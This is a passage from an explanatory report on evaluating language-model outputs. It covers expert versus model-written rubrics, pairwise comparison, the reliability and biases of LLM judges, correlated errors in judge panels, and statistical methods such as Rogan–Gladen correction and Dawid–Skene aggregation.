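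No human marked any of these answers, so the study measures reliability and not validity. The result may also depend on the kind of question. Nagl cites a study of German law exams in which the grading scheme improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did, and the two together improved it most, though the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less. A legal case can have several defensible solutions, so a sample solution gives the grader less information than an exam key does, which may explain the difference. On four American law finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a general prompt. Schemes seem to help people too. On a German mock exam, the grades that different correctors gave the same script were 2.94 points apart with a scheme and 5.25 points apart in another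 group without one.

A discharge summary, a memo or a research review has no official answer, so the criteria have to contain the knowledge needed to grade it. With a criterion such as "states that the ward doctors halved the bisoprolol dose on day three", the grader knows what to look for. If the criterion is only "describes medication changes clearly", the grader has to work out what the changes were, and Lin's results suggest that grades will then drift upwards and bunch together. Writing the specific version requires reading the patient's notes, so the expert work moves from grading to writing the rubric.

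Lin's study gives little evidence that the judges can grade prose reliably. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks for which the exam board publishes no answer. On these, the judges scored the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance they had, including a rubric with 26 levels. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from bad, and only human marks could show which.

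Specific criteria can also penalize correct answers when a question has more than one, because the rubric's writer may have had only one in mind. Nagl gives the example of an exam question worth 4 points whose answer determines whether a later question, worth 6, arises. A student who argues defensibly that the later question does not arise can earn at most 4 of the 10 points. Marking that student's paper out of 4 instead would give full marks for less work. An examiner has to foresee such answers, decide how to score them, and send any unforeseen ones to a person.

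### Rubrics that models write

Good rubrics take a lot of expert time to write. Nagl cites a Chinese legal test in which each item, including its rubric, took experts about three hours to build. Developers who also train systems on rubric scores need far more rubrics than experts can write at that pace, and many of them therefore have models write the rubrics.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one, favouring hard cases, such as pairs in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses. Judge models then picked the better response under three conditions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

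| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For all seven models tested, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with the models' own. On a random sample of 100 pairs, a Gemini judge was right 83.0% of the time with human rubrics and 54.0% with generated ones. The accuracy of two human graders on the same sample fell from 92.0% to 61.0%. Since people did almost as badly as the model with the generated rubrics, the main problem was the criteria, not how the judge applied them.

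One instruction in the test asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that invents a rate of 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails. Similarly, for harmful requests, generated rubrics often listed the details the user had asked for, when the right response was to refuse. With generated rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in fewer than 30% of the safety pairs, compared with about 90% with human rubrics. Having the models write more rubrics, or revise them, did not close the gap.

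These pairs were meant to mislead, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary outputs. The judges also made mistakes with human-written rubrics. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one response failed this requirement, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. An evaluator can prevent this error by using the judge only to decide whether each criterion is met, then calculating the result with ordinary software.

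A person writing criteria from the instruction alone can also overlook things that become obvious on reading a few attempts. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has models attempt a task several times and turns the differences between the attempts into criteria. The paper's example is a request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. One attempt writes formulas, and another pastes in the finished numbers. Both show the right totals, but the pasted ones won't update when somebody corrects a sales figure. A third attempt changes the style of a heading on another sheet, and the request leaves unclear whether that counts as a change.

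Reading attempts side by side can expose four defects in a rubric:

- A criterion is unfair if attempts that do what the user wanted still fail it.
- The rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in a way that matters and no criterion covers the difference.
- A criterion does not discriminate if every attempt gets the same verdict. It may still be worth keeping, for instance as a safety requirement that every attempt happens to meet.
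- A criterion is uncheckable if the grader cannot find evidence to decide it, so that repeated gradings give different verdicts.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks that come with reference solutions. Graders using RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 outputs that were clearly wrong compared with the reference, while graders using rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original workbook passed 42.6%. Graders failed none of the 190 outputs that matched the reference when using RubricCraft's rubrics, and 2.6% when using the simpler ones.

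Most of this gain came from the reference solution and a better prompt, rather than from comparing attempts. RubricCraft's first drafts, before any repair, performed about as well as its finished rubrics. Its rubric writer had also seen how the reference solution differed from the original workbook, and in the main test the system drew on attempts by only one model. The result fits Lin's finding about official answers.

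A separate trial, with attempts from three families of models, is better evidence for the idea. It led to changes in 20 rubrics that had stayed the same when only a single model's attempt was used. AI reviewers examined 19 of the changed rubrics and judged 11 to be better, 4 neutral and 4 worse. They also concluded that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. Some of the harmful changes made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared. Reading varied attempts looks like a good way to find gaps in a rubric, but an expert should still approve the changes.

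### Picking the better of two outputs

Some evaluators do without criteria and ask the grader which of two outputs is better. This is pairwise comparison. To turn many such choices into a ranking, they often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output i a strength sᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

An output with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. Software finds the strengths that best fit the graders' choices.

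*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubrics on 30 commercial law tasks, such as drafting a client email about the restrictions on a company between signing and closing a deal. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, which deducted points for faults such as invented content. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. 51 practising lawyers assessed the responses, using a rubric for some tasks and comparison for others.

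| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of single judgements that put the better output first | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

In the middle row a tie counts as half, so 0.5 is chance. Individual lawyers were much less accurate with comparisons than the correlation of 0.908 suggests, because the correlation pools about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 lawyers each had an independent 0.669 probability of choosing correctly, their majority would be right about 93% of the time. A firm that asked one lawyer to compare two memos would get the order wrong about a third of the time.

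Length is a more serious complication, because the better outputs were usually longer. The researchers took 300 further pairs, rewrote the weaker output in each to reverse which was longer, and had some of the lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better outputs was associated with length. Removing that share lowers the 0.669 to roughly 0.56, not far above the 0.542 for rubrics, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. But Yang and colleagues point out that good legal work may need to be longer because it covers more exceptions and edge cases, in which case the adjustment also removes some real differences in quality.

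The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to detecting the differences in quality. When the researchers compared outputs from different levels on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A rubric that checks whether a memo covers a clause will not separate a subtle treatment from a plain one. Nagl objects that the prompts moved every quality up or down together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, which a rubric can detect. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, its deductions cancelled out the extra points that better outputs had earned. Ignoring the deductions brought its ranking much closer to the intended one, but made little difference for the lawyers.

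So JudgmentBench shows that lawyers could rank these outputs better by comparing them than by using these rubrics. It does not show whether comparison would also work better than rubrics that experts had tested on sample answers and revised.

Comparison is not always quick, either. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations set tasks based on their own work. The tasks took an average of seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the models' work against a professional's without being told which was which, although some models had a recognisable style. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but OpenAI still recommends human graders. The gap between this hour and the two minutes taken by Yang and colleagues' lawyers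 partly reflects the size of the files. It may also reflect how much of each output the graders read, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their lawyers could have saved time with shortcuts such as favouring the longer text.

### Better is not the same as good enough

Supporters of rubrics reply that a ranking does not show whether any of the outputs is fit for use. If three discharge summaries all give ten times the correct dose of a drug, a doctor can still say which one is best written. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same limitation. It gives the same probabilities for strengths of 3 and 1 as for strengths of 300 and 100, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether all the outputs are good or all are bad. Nagl adds that a student ranked against classmates gets no reasons for the result and no advice on what was missing, and that the result could change with different classmates.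 Yang and colleagues accept much of this, and argue that rubrics may remain valuable for explaining why one output is better, even where they rank outputs poorly.

GDPval avoids part of the problem by including a professional's work in every comparison. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. This is some evidence of absolute quality, provided that the professional's work was acceptable. But a model's report can be better than the professional's on most points and still contain an error that no client would tolerate, and a report that loses the comparison may still be usable.

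The two methods can also be combined. Yang and colleagues suggest that graders use a rubric to guide their comparisons instead of adding up points. In the study of American law finals that Nagl cites, a judge model that used the rubric to compare answers did only about as well as one that scored each answer separately, despite the extra comparisons. For approving a system, a more promising combination is to compare its outputs with one that experts consider barely acceptable. The experts would need to agree on why that output is acceptable, and their reasons would make a good first draft of a rubric.

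## How reliable are language models as graders?

To use a language model as a grader, an evaluator gives it a prompt containing the task, the output and the criteria. The judge model replies with a verdict, often with a short reason. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The benchmark tests coding agents, which are language models that do programming work on their own. In one part of it, the judge receives a request to reorganise some code, the agent's changes, and one criterion written by an expert. It must answer yes or no and justify the answer, and it is instructed not to consider whether the criterion is desirable. Other evaluators ask the judge for a score, or for the better of two outputs.

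Using language models as graders became more common after 2023, when Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench was a set of open-ended questions for chat assistants, with human verdicts on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes as comparable to the agreement between people. The 2023 paper also described how model judges could be biased towards an answer because of its position, because it was longer, or because they had written it.

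Agreement with people is only one part of reliability. It also matters whether a judge repeats its own verdicts and whether different judges agree.

### Does a judge repeat its verdicts?

Recent language models almost always give the same verdict when they grade the same answer repeatedly on well-defined criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers about software five times. All five verdicts matched in 99.2% of the 510 rubric evaluations.

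Language models repeat their verdicts less often when the decision is harder. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent the same pairs of answers twice to five language models of 2026. The models repeated 97% to 99.6% of their verdicts on mathematics and science questions, where one answer was clearly better written, and 91% to 98% on a wide range of user requests. The models in Lin's study of Taiwanese exams, which often had several score levels to choose from, gave exactly the same score in 73% of repeated gradings.

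A highly repeatable judge can still be a poor one. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position half the time. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges they re-ran, 0.992 out of 1, but it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

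### Do different judges agree?

For SWE Atlas, three language models from different companies graded the same responses, producing 1,306 verdicts on individual criteria. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.837 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 0.746 between Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.739 between Opus and GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this agreement to the criteria, each of which checks one thing and can be understood on its own.

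A judge can show good agreement on single criteria and still get many overall results wrong. In SWE Atlas, an answer to a question about code passes only if it meets every one of about ten criteria. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria that an answer met, and these mistakes were independent, it would fail about 18% of perfect answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Judges can also appear to disagree when they cannot tell outputs apart. Lin's exams included six questions, mostly writing tasks, that had no published marking criteria. The ICC for these was only 0.47, but the judges' scores for the same answer were no further apart than on questions with detailed criteria. The ICC was low because the judges gave every answer nearly the same mark, so small differences between judges made up a large share of the variation.

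### Do judges agree with experts?

SWE Atlas compared 200 human gradings with those of three language models. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, which became the benchmark's judge. These figures are high partly because three experts had reviewed every task, and any criterion that at least two of them called invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive had been removed. Agreement may therefore be lower on rubrics that have not been filtered this way.

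*QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial knowledge and reasoning, compared automatic grading with expert grading on 300 answers. Agreement was above 95% on closed questions and 88.5% on open-ended ones. But on the open-ended questions, the judge saw an answer key and decided whether each answer had roughly the same meaning as the key. Most disagreements with the experts were about borderline cases. The 88.5% therefore measures how well a judge can match an answer to a key, which is much easier than grading a discharge summary.

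Norman and colleagues show how much the task matters. They tested the same judges against human preferences from MT-Bench and against JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. The table gives the kappas for four of the 21 judges.

| Judge | Human preferences | Objective correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
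| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |

Better models are much better judges on the items with a correct answer, but the strongest and weakest models in the table score almost the same on preferences. One likely reason is that people's preferences vary, so a more capable judge has little room to agree with them more often.

Raw agreement on MT-Bench was about 85% for the better judges, far above their kappas. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, accounts for only part of the gap. If chance agreement were one in three, as they suggest, 85% would correspond to a kappa of 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Much of the gap probably comes from judges and people disagreeing about which answers were equally good.

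Agreement with experts has been much worse in some legal and medical work. One model gave high marks to written judgments that the Polish procurement examiners had failed, and two others missed most of the hallucinations in health-record summaries. The SWE Atlas judges had an easier task because an expert had already specified a visible feature of the code to check for. The procurement judge had to identify errors serious enough to outweigh everything else, and finding hallucinations requires checking each statement against a long record for small differences. A good kappa on coding criteria is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be reliable on either task.

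### Testing for bias

To measure a bias, a tester changes one feature that should not affect the verdict and counts how many verdicts change. This is a metamorphic test of the judge. Some verdicts would change anyway if the tester sent the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract those:

excess = (share of verdicts unchanged on repetition) − (share unchanged after the edit)

If a judge repeats 97% of its verdicts but keeps only 89% after the tester pads one answer with filler, the padding has raised the share of changed verdicts by 8 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues ran twelve such tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also moved several of the edits from the worse answer to the better one. If only the worse answers were padded, a judge that marks down padding would look accurate.

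For the two 2024 judges, swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the comparison in the same order did. For the 2026 judges, the difference was at most 6 per 100, so order bias had nearly disappeared on these pairs.

The effect of order remains large on some other tasks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges that had to choose between two summaries. Swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them it was the second position. On the chat answers that Norman and colleagues used, the same model was only 4 percentage points away from an even split. Claude Opus 4.6 chose each position almost equally often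 on those chat answers, but *Tampered ML* (2026) found that order clearly affected its verdicts when it compared a sound research design with one containing a planted flaw.

Language models probably change their verdicts partly because some decisions are close. If two summaries are nearly equal in quality, their order can decide the result. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that gives a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. In most of their tests, edits reversed 30% of the verdicts these models gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

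A judge can choose the first and second positions equally often and still be affected by order. Suppose it sees 100 pairs in both orders, chooses whichever answer comes first in ten pairs, and chooses whichever comes second in another ten. The split between positions is even, but order determined the result for 20 pairs. Evaluators should therefore also count the pairs in which the judge's preferred answer changes with the order. Asking in both orders doubles the number of judgments, but it identifies these unstable pairs, which the evaluator can treat as ties or send to a person.

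**Length.** Older judges tended to reward longer answers, but some newer ones penalize them. Lukassen and colleagues found that padding the better answer made all five 2026 judges switch away from it often enough to count as a bias, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding.

The evidence conflicts for models between these two generations. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where 0 is neutral and positive values mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Norman and colleagues had tested all three models, but on answers that differed in many ways besides length, which may have hidden the effect.

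A correlation between answer length and score can also suggest a bias that isn't there. In Lin's study, longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5 wrote answers more than twice as long as those of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and both averaged about 87% of full marks. Within a question, the longer answers probably scored higher because they covered more of what the rubric required.

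Whether judges favour answers from their own model family is hard to test, because a tester cannot change who wrote an answer without changing the answer itself. One solution is to have judges from several families grade the same answers. When Lin did this with rubrics, Luna judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Neither family gained noticeably from grading its own answers. However, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested models that judge images as well as text, found that judges tended to favour their own outputs. The rubrics may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

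Testers can also keep the answer the same and change only the name attached to it. Lukassen and colleagues attributed the worse answer to a famous model and the better one to a weaker model, and found no bias in the 2026 language models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels do shift verdicts when they attribute an answer to the judge itself or to another model. Hiding the names avoids this problem, although a judge may still recognise its own style.

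**Tone and apparent authority.** The verdicts of the 2026 judges still changed when Lukassen and colleagues rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or added an invented citation to the better answer. These judges picked the better mathematics or science answer 94% to 98% of the time before any edits, and 77% to 84% of the time across the padding and tone tests.

Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because the two answers differed mainly in clarity and an emotional rewrite can make a clear answer less clear. Distrusting an invented citation may also be good judgement. People would have to grade the same rewritten answers to separate bias from sound judgement.

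There is less evidence on whether graders favor a confident tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* lists a preference for confident, authoritative answers, even wrong ones, as a known bias, but Lukassen and colleagues did not test it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes a test using questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to attract common misconceptions. To isolate the effect of tone, a tester would rewrite a wrong answer to sound certain without changing its claims, then check whether it beats the correct answer more often than before.

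### Why a panel adds less than expected

Evaluators often combine several judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. But Lukassen and colleagues report that typed decision models and ordinary judges, for example, tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the standard was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

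n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. However many judges with this correlation an evaluator adds, the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not share. But the correlation between judges' errors was similar on a second task, choosing the better of two responses, so ambiguous sentences are unlikely to explain all of it.

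Stronger judges do not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
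| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding small models to the six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges but raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the three strongest judges were more accurate than this larger panel. The equivalent number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain but does not predict how often the majority will be right.

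A panel of language models can still help when its members make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of judge and prompt. They were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt for the same judge.

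Counting every judge's vote as independent also makes weak evidence look strong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether one system was better than another. In up to 28% of the sets, the difference was statistically significant when each vote counted separately but not when each comparison counted once. An evaluator with ten judges and 100 comparisons should count 100 observations, not 1,000.

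### Correcting a pass rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, simple algebra can correct the overall pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The observed pass rate combines good outputs that passed with bad ones that slipped through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

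Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 62% of a system's outputs, and it passes 90% of good outputs (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 80% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.8). The corrected pass rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. This matches the observed rate, because if 60 of 100 outputs are good, the judge passes 54 of them and 8 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 62. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

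The correction is only two points because the two kinds of error nearly cancel here. If the specificity were 0.7, the corrected rate would be 53%. The formula corrects only the total and cannot identify the eight bad outputs among the 62 that passed.

The evaluator needs trusted human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show why the judge's verdicts alone are not enough. Many combinations of sensitivity, specificity and true pass rate produce the same observed pass rate of 62%, and collecting more verdicts does not help identify the correct one. Without human labels, an evaluator can still rank systems on a pass-or-fail scale if the judge has the same error rates for every system and is more likely to pass good outputs than bad ones. With three or more score levels, even ranking can be impossible without further assumptions.

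The precision of the corrected rate also depends on the number of labels. Suppose the 62% comes from 500 outputs, and the evaluator estimated sensitivity from 100 good outputs and specificity from 100 bad ones. The usual 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the observed rate and about 9 for the corrected rate, which gives the corrected rate a range of roughly 51% to 69%. The corrected rate has a wider margin because the estimated error rates are uncertain and dividing by 0.7 magnifies every error.

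The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates have not changed since the evaluator measured them, but the judge's biases can make those rates differ between systems. For example, an evaluator might measure the judge's errors on one system's plain summaries and then grade a new system that pads its text. If the judge fails good summaries because they are padded, its sensitivity is lower for the new system, and the corrected rate will be too low. The labelled examples should therefore come from the system under test.

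### Estimating reliability and quality together

Evaluators who want a ranking and have no human labels can estimate the judges' reliability from their choices. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, do this by extending the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that judge k prefers system i to system j is

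P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here s is a system's quality score, on a logarithmic scale, and γₖ describes how strongly judge k responds to differences in quality. If γ is 1 for every judge, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In one of the paper's experiments, the estimates of γ ranged from 3.51 for kimi-k2-thinking-turbo to 0.046 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. If two systems' scores differ by 0.5, the Kimi judge should choose the better one 85% of the time and the DeepSeek judge 51% of the time.

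Software finds the scores and the values of γ that make the observed choices most probable. A judge whose choices fit the overall ranking gets a high γ and so has more influence on that ranking, while a judge whose choices look random has almost no influence.

In simulations where the model's assumptions held, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. The ordinary model, which treats all judges as equal, produced intervals that missed the true score more often as the data grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. Xu and colleagues also ranked 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955 with judge weights and 0.9699 without. Both correlations are high, but the chatbots, which date from GPT-4's time, differed greatly in quality, so they were easier to rank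 than close competitors would be. The weights moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its score of 0.728 was almost identical to second-place Claude-v1's 0.725.

The method assumes that a single ranking underlies all the choices, that each judge is equally discerning on every kind of task, and that judges err independently once their reliability and the systems' quality are taken into account. The error correlations above make independence doubtful. Suppose eight of ten judges prefer longer answers and the other two judge accuracy well. The eight may get high values of γ because their choices fit a common ranking, while the two accurate judges get low ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that γ measures how well a judge follows the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct, and leave shared biases to future work. The method can rank systems without human labels, but an evaluator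 still needs some trusted human comparisons to check whether the judges share a bias.

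## When experts disagree, what should a grader be checked against?

Evaluators usually check a judge model against human ratings, but raters often disagree, as the physicians did in HealthBench and the professionals did in GDPval. Somebody has to decide what the conflicting ratings mean before an evaluator can say whether the judge is right about those items.

### Why competent people disagree

Suppose five doctors grade the same discharge summary, and three call it safe to send while two call it unsafe. Their disagreement could have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

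| Cause | What might have happened | Do more raters help? | Does training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | A doctor skipped a line of the medication list | Yes | A little |
| Differences in skill | Two doctors recognised a dangerous drug combination and three did not | Only if most raters have the skill | Yes |
| Missing information | The doctors made different guesses about a kidney test they had not seen | No | No, they need the test result |
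| Vague criteria | "Safe" could mean free of errors, or free of errors likely to cause harm | No | Yes, by imposing one meaning |
| Differing values | Some doctors put completeness first, others a text short enough for a busy colleague to read | No | Only by telling raters whose priorities to apply |

Adding raters works well against slips. If each doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no items and their slips are independent, the majority of three doctors is right about 97%. But adding raters can make the majority verdict worse when the problem is a lack of skill. If only 40% of doctors would recognise the drug combination, the majority of three recognises it 35% of the time and the majority of eleven only 25%. When the cause is vague criteria or differing values, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely.

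Training raters can also raise agreement without improving the grades, because the grades are only as useful as the definition the raters learn. If the raters have different values, training them until they agree hides the disagreement from whoever uses the grades.

Evaluators can't tell from a three-to-two vote alone why the doctors disagreed. They can learn more by asking the doctors for their reasons, giving them the missing test result, or having them grade the summary again after a few weeks. Few datasets include this information, so most methods start with only the votes and assume a cause.

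### Recovering one true label

The simplest assumption is that each item has one true label and that disagreement is error. This assumption leads to majority voting, which gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights raters by their reliability, even when nobody knows the true labels.

The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater an error matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might give. For instance, one entry is the probability that the rater answers "dog" when the truth is "cat", an example from *HITSnDIFFs* (2024). If the matrices are known, the probability that an item's true label is k follows from the ratings:

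P(k | ratings) ∝ πₖ × e₁(k, r₁) × e₂(k, r₂) × …

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, rⱼ is the label that rater j gave, and eⱼ(k, rⱼ) is the probability that rater j gives that label when the true label is k.

Suppose 20% of summaries are unsafe. Anna, a careful rater, calls 95% of unsafe summaries unsafe and wrongly says the same of 5% of safe ones. Ben and Carl each catch only 60% of unsafe summaries and wrongly flag 30% of safe ones. Anna calls a summary unsafe, and the other two call it safe:

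- Unsafe: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0304
- Safe: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196

The probability that the summary is unsafe is 0.0304 / (0.0304 + 0.0196) = 0.61. The majority vote would have passed it.

In practice nobody knows the matrices, so software estimates them together with the labels:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of each item's true label, such as the share of votes for each option.
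2. Treat these estimates as correct, and calculate how common each label is and how often each rater makes each error.
3. Put the results into the formula to get new probabilities for each item's true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an example of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018), the algorithm finds estimates that fit the ratings better than nearby estimates do, but not necessarily better than all others, so a poor starting point can give a poor answer.

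The method needs enough raters. With J raters and K labels, it has (JK + 1)(K − 1) unknown quantities, according to *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012). Two raters and two labels give five unknowns, but the ratings provide only three independent facts, because there are four possible pairs of answers and their shares must add up to 100%. Many different sets of error rates will therefore fit equally well. With three raters and two labels, there are seven unknowns and seven facts. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to just two raters, both language models that classified code comments, but started the estimation from 400 human labels.

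The method can work well when each item has one correct answer. *BayesPath* (2026) describes an AI system that examines several views of each microscope slide of human tissue. An adapted Dawid–Skene model estimated the system's errors from its votes alone. The estimates included the system's main mistakes, such as taking heart tissue for muscle and spleen for oesophagus, and the researchers confirmed these mistakes against the true labels.

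Other assumptions are harder to defend for the work that experts grade. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two: each rater behaves the same way throughout, and raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Judge models clearly violate the independence assumption, and doctors who learned from the same textbook may too. The calculation then counts their shared mistakes as evidence of reliability. The basic model also ignores the difficulty of items (*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, 2013), so a doctor who grades the hardest summaries will look less skilled than one who grades the easy ones.

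Assuming a single true label is most misleading when criteria are vague. Suppose ten people label comments as harmful or harmless. Seven take "harmful" to mean a risk of physical harm, and three include emotional harm, so they vote seven to three that each insult is harmless. Because the seven agree with one another almost perfectly, a model that assumes one true label estimates that the other three often mislabel harmless comments as harmful. It then assigns each insult a probability near 100% of being harmless, even though only 70% of the labelers voted that way.

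### Keeping the spread of ratings

An evaluator can instead keep the whole distribution of ratings. If seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, the majority vote gives the hard label "toxic", while the soft label is 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". The judge model then has to predict these shares.

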